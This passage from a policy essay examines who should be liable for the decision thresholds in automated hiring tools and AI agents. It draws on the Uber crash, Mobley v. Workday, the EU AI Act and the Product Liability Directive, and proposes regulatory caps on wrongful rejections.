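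The Board named the operator, who had been watching a phone, as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and poor safety culture as contributing factors, along with insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

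The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The operator did neglect a clear duty. But the engineers had chosen the one-second delay for every future emergency, and nobody prosecuted them or their managers. A recruiter who approves the 150th rejection of the day is in a similar position to the operator, though no lives are at risk.

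### Questions no court has decided

Courts have begun to consider who is responsible for hiring software, but not who is responsible for its thresholds. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, a software company, on the theory that it acted as the agent of the employers that used its tools. The ruling let the case continue but did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. In its *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), Wolf Theiss expects court decisions on the new European product liability rules to take some time, because the rules cover only new products.

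For AI agents, no court appears to have decided:

- whether an employer that changes a cutoff becomes the provider under the AI Act;
- whether a badly chosen default cutoff makes a policy engine a defective product;
- whether a model maker is liable when an update makes a customer's cutoff stale;
- whether a rejection is still "solely" automated if a recruiter approves nearly everything;
- how much protection a company gains by following its own documented threshold.

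### Who should choose the number

The argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it knows the context. An employer knows how many applicants it has, how good its recruiters are at catching errors, and whether it can reverse a mistake before the job is filled. The SEC's rule puts responsibility on the broker for a similar reason. But a small employer can't test a threshold well. If it rejects 40 people a year, it would need more than 11 years to collect the 459 rejections needed to support a 1% limit. A provider with 100 such customers could collect them in about six weeks. The employer also bears only part of the harm when it sets the cutoff too high.

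Vendors mostly place responsibility on others. *Authorization for AI agents* (Olivier, 2026), written for Cerbos, which sells a policy engine for agents, says that the AI Act's duties belong to the provider of the AI system. It states, "We do not satisfy Article 9 for you," and says that any vendor that promises compliance is "selling you a story". This is largely right about the Act, but it doesn't settle who is responsible for a default number. A vendor that suggests a score of 700 for sending email knows that many customers will use 700, and is better able than they are to test it.

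A disclaimer also has limited legal force. Under the Product Liability Directive, a contract can't exclude or limit liability towards an injured person. Companies can still divide the cost among themselves, so an employer may recover little from a vendor whose contract caps its liability.

Olivier also recommends giving every agent a named human owner and stopping the agent if that person leaves the company. That would make it easier to find out who chose a threshold and why. But it could also give the company someone to blame if the owner lacks the authority or the data to change the threshold.

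Levy and Perl would have a public authority set the acceptable failure rate. This would prevent a provider from choosing whichever limit its product already meets, and applicants would get the same protection from every employer. But an official number could become outdated for everyone at once. The Product Liability Directive also exempts a manufacturer from liability if the defect is due to compliance with legal requirements, so if the law fixed a cutoff that turned out to be too lax, an injured person might be unable to recover anything from the company that applied it.

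An authority could avoid much of this problem by limiting wrongful rejections instead of setting the cutoff. For example, it could require that no more than 1% of unreviewed rejections be wrongful and specify how to check a sample. The provider would then have to show that rejections based on its score can stay within the limit, and the employer would have to keep checking that they do for its own applicants. Each would be responsible for the faults it is best placed to find, and neither could defend a failure by saying that the cutoff was the recommended 0.6.
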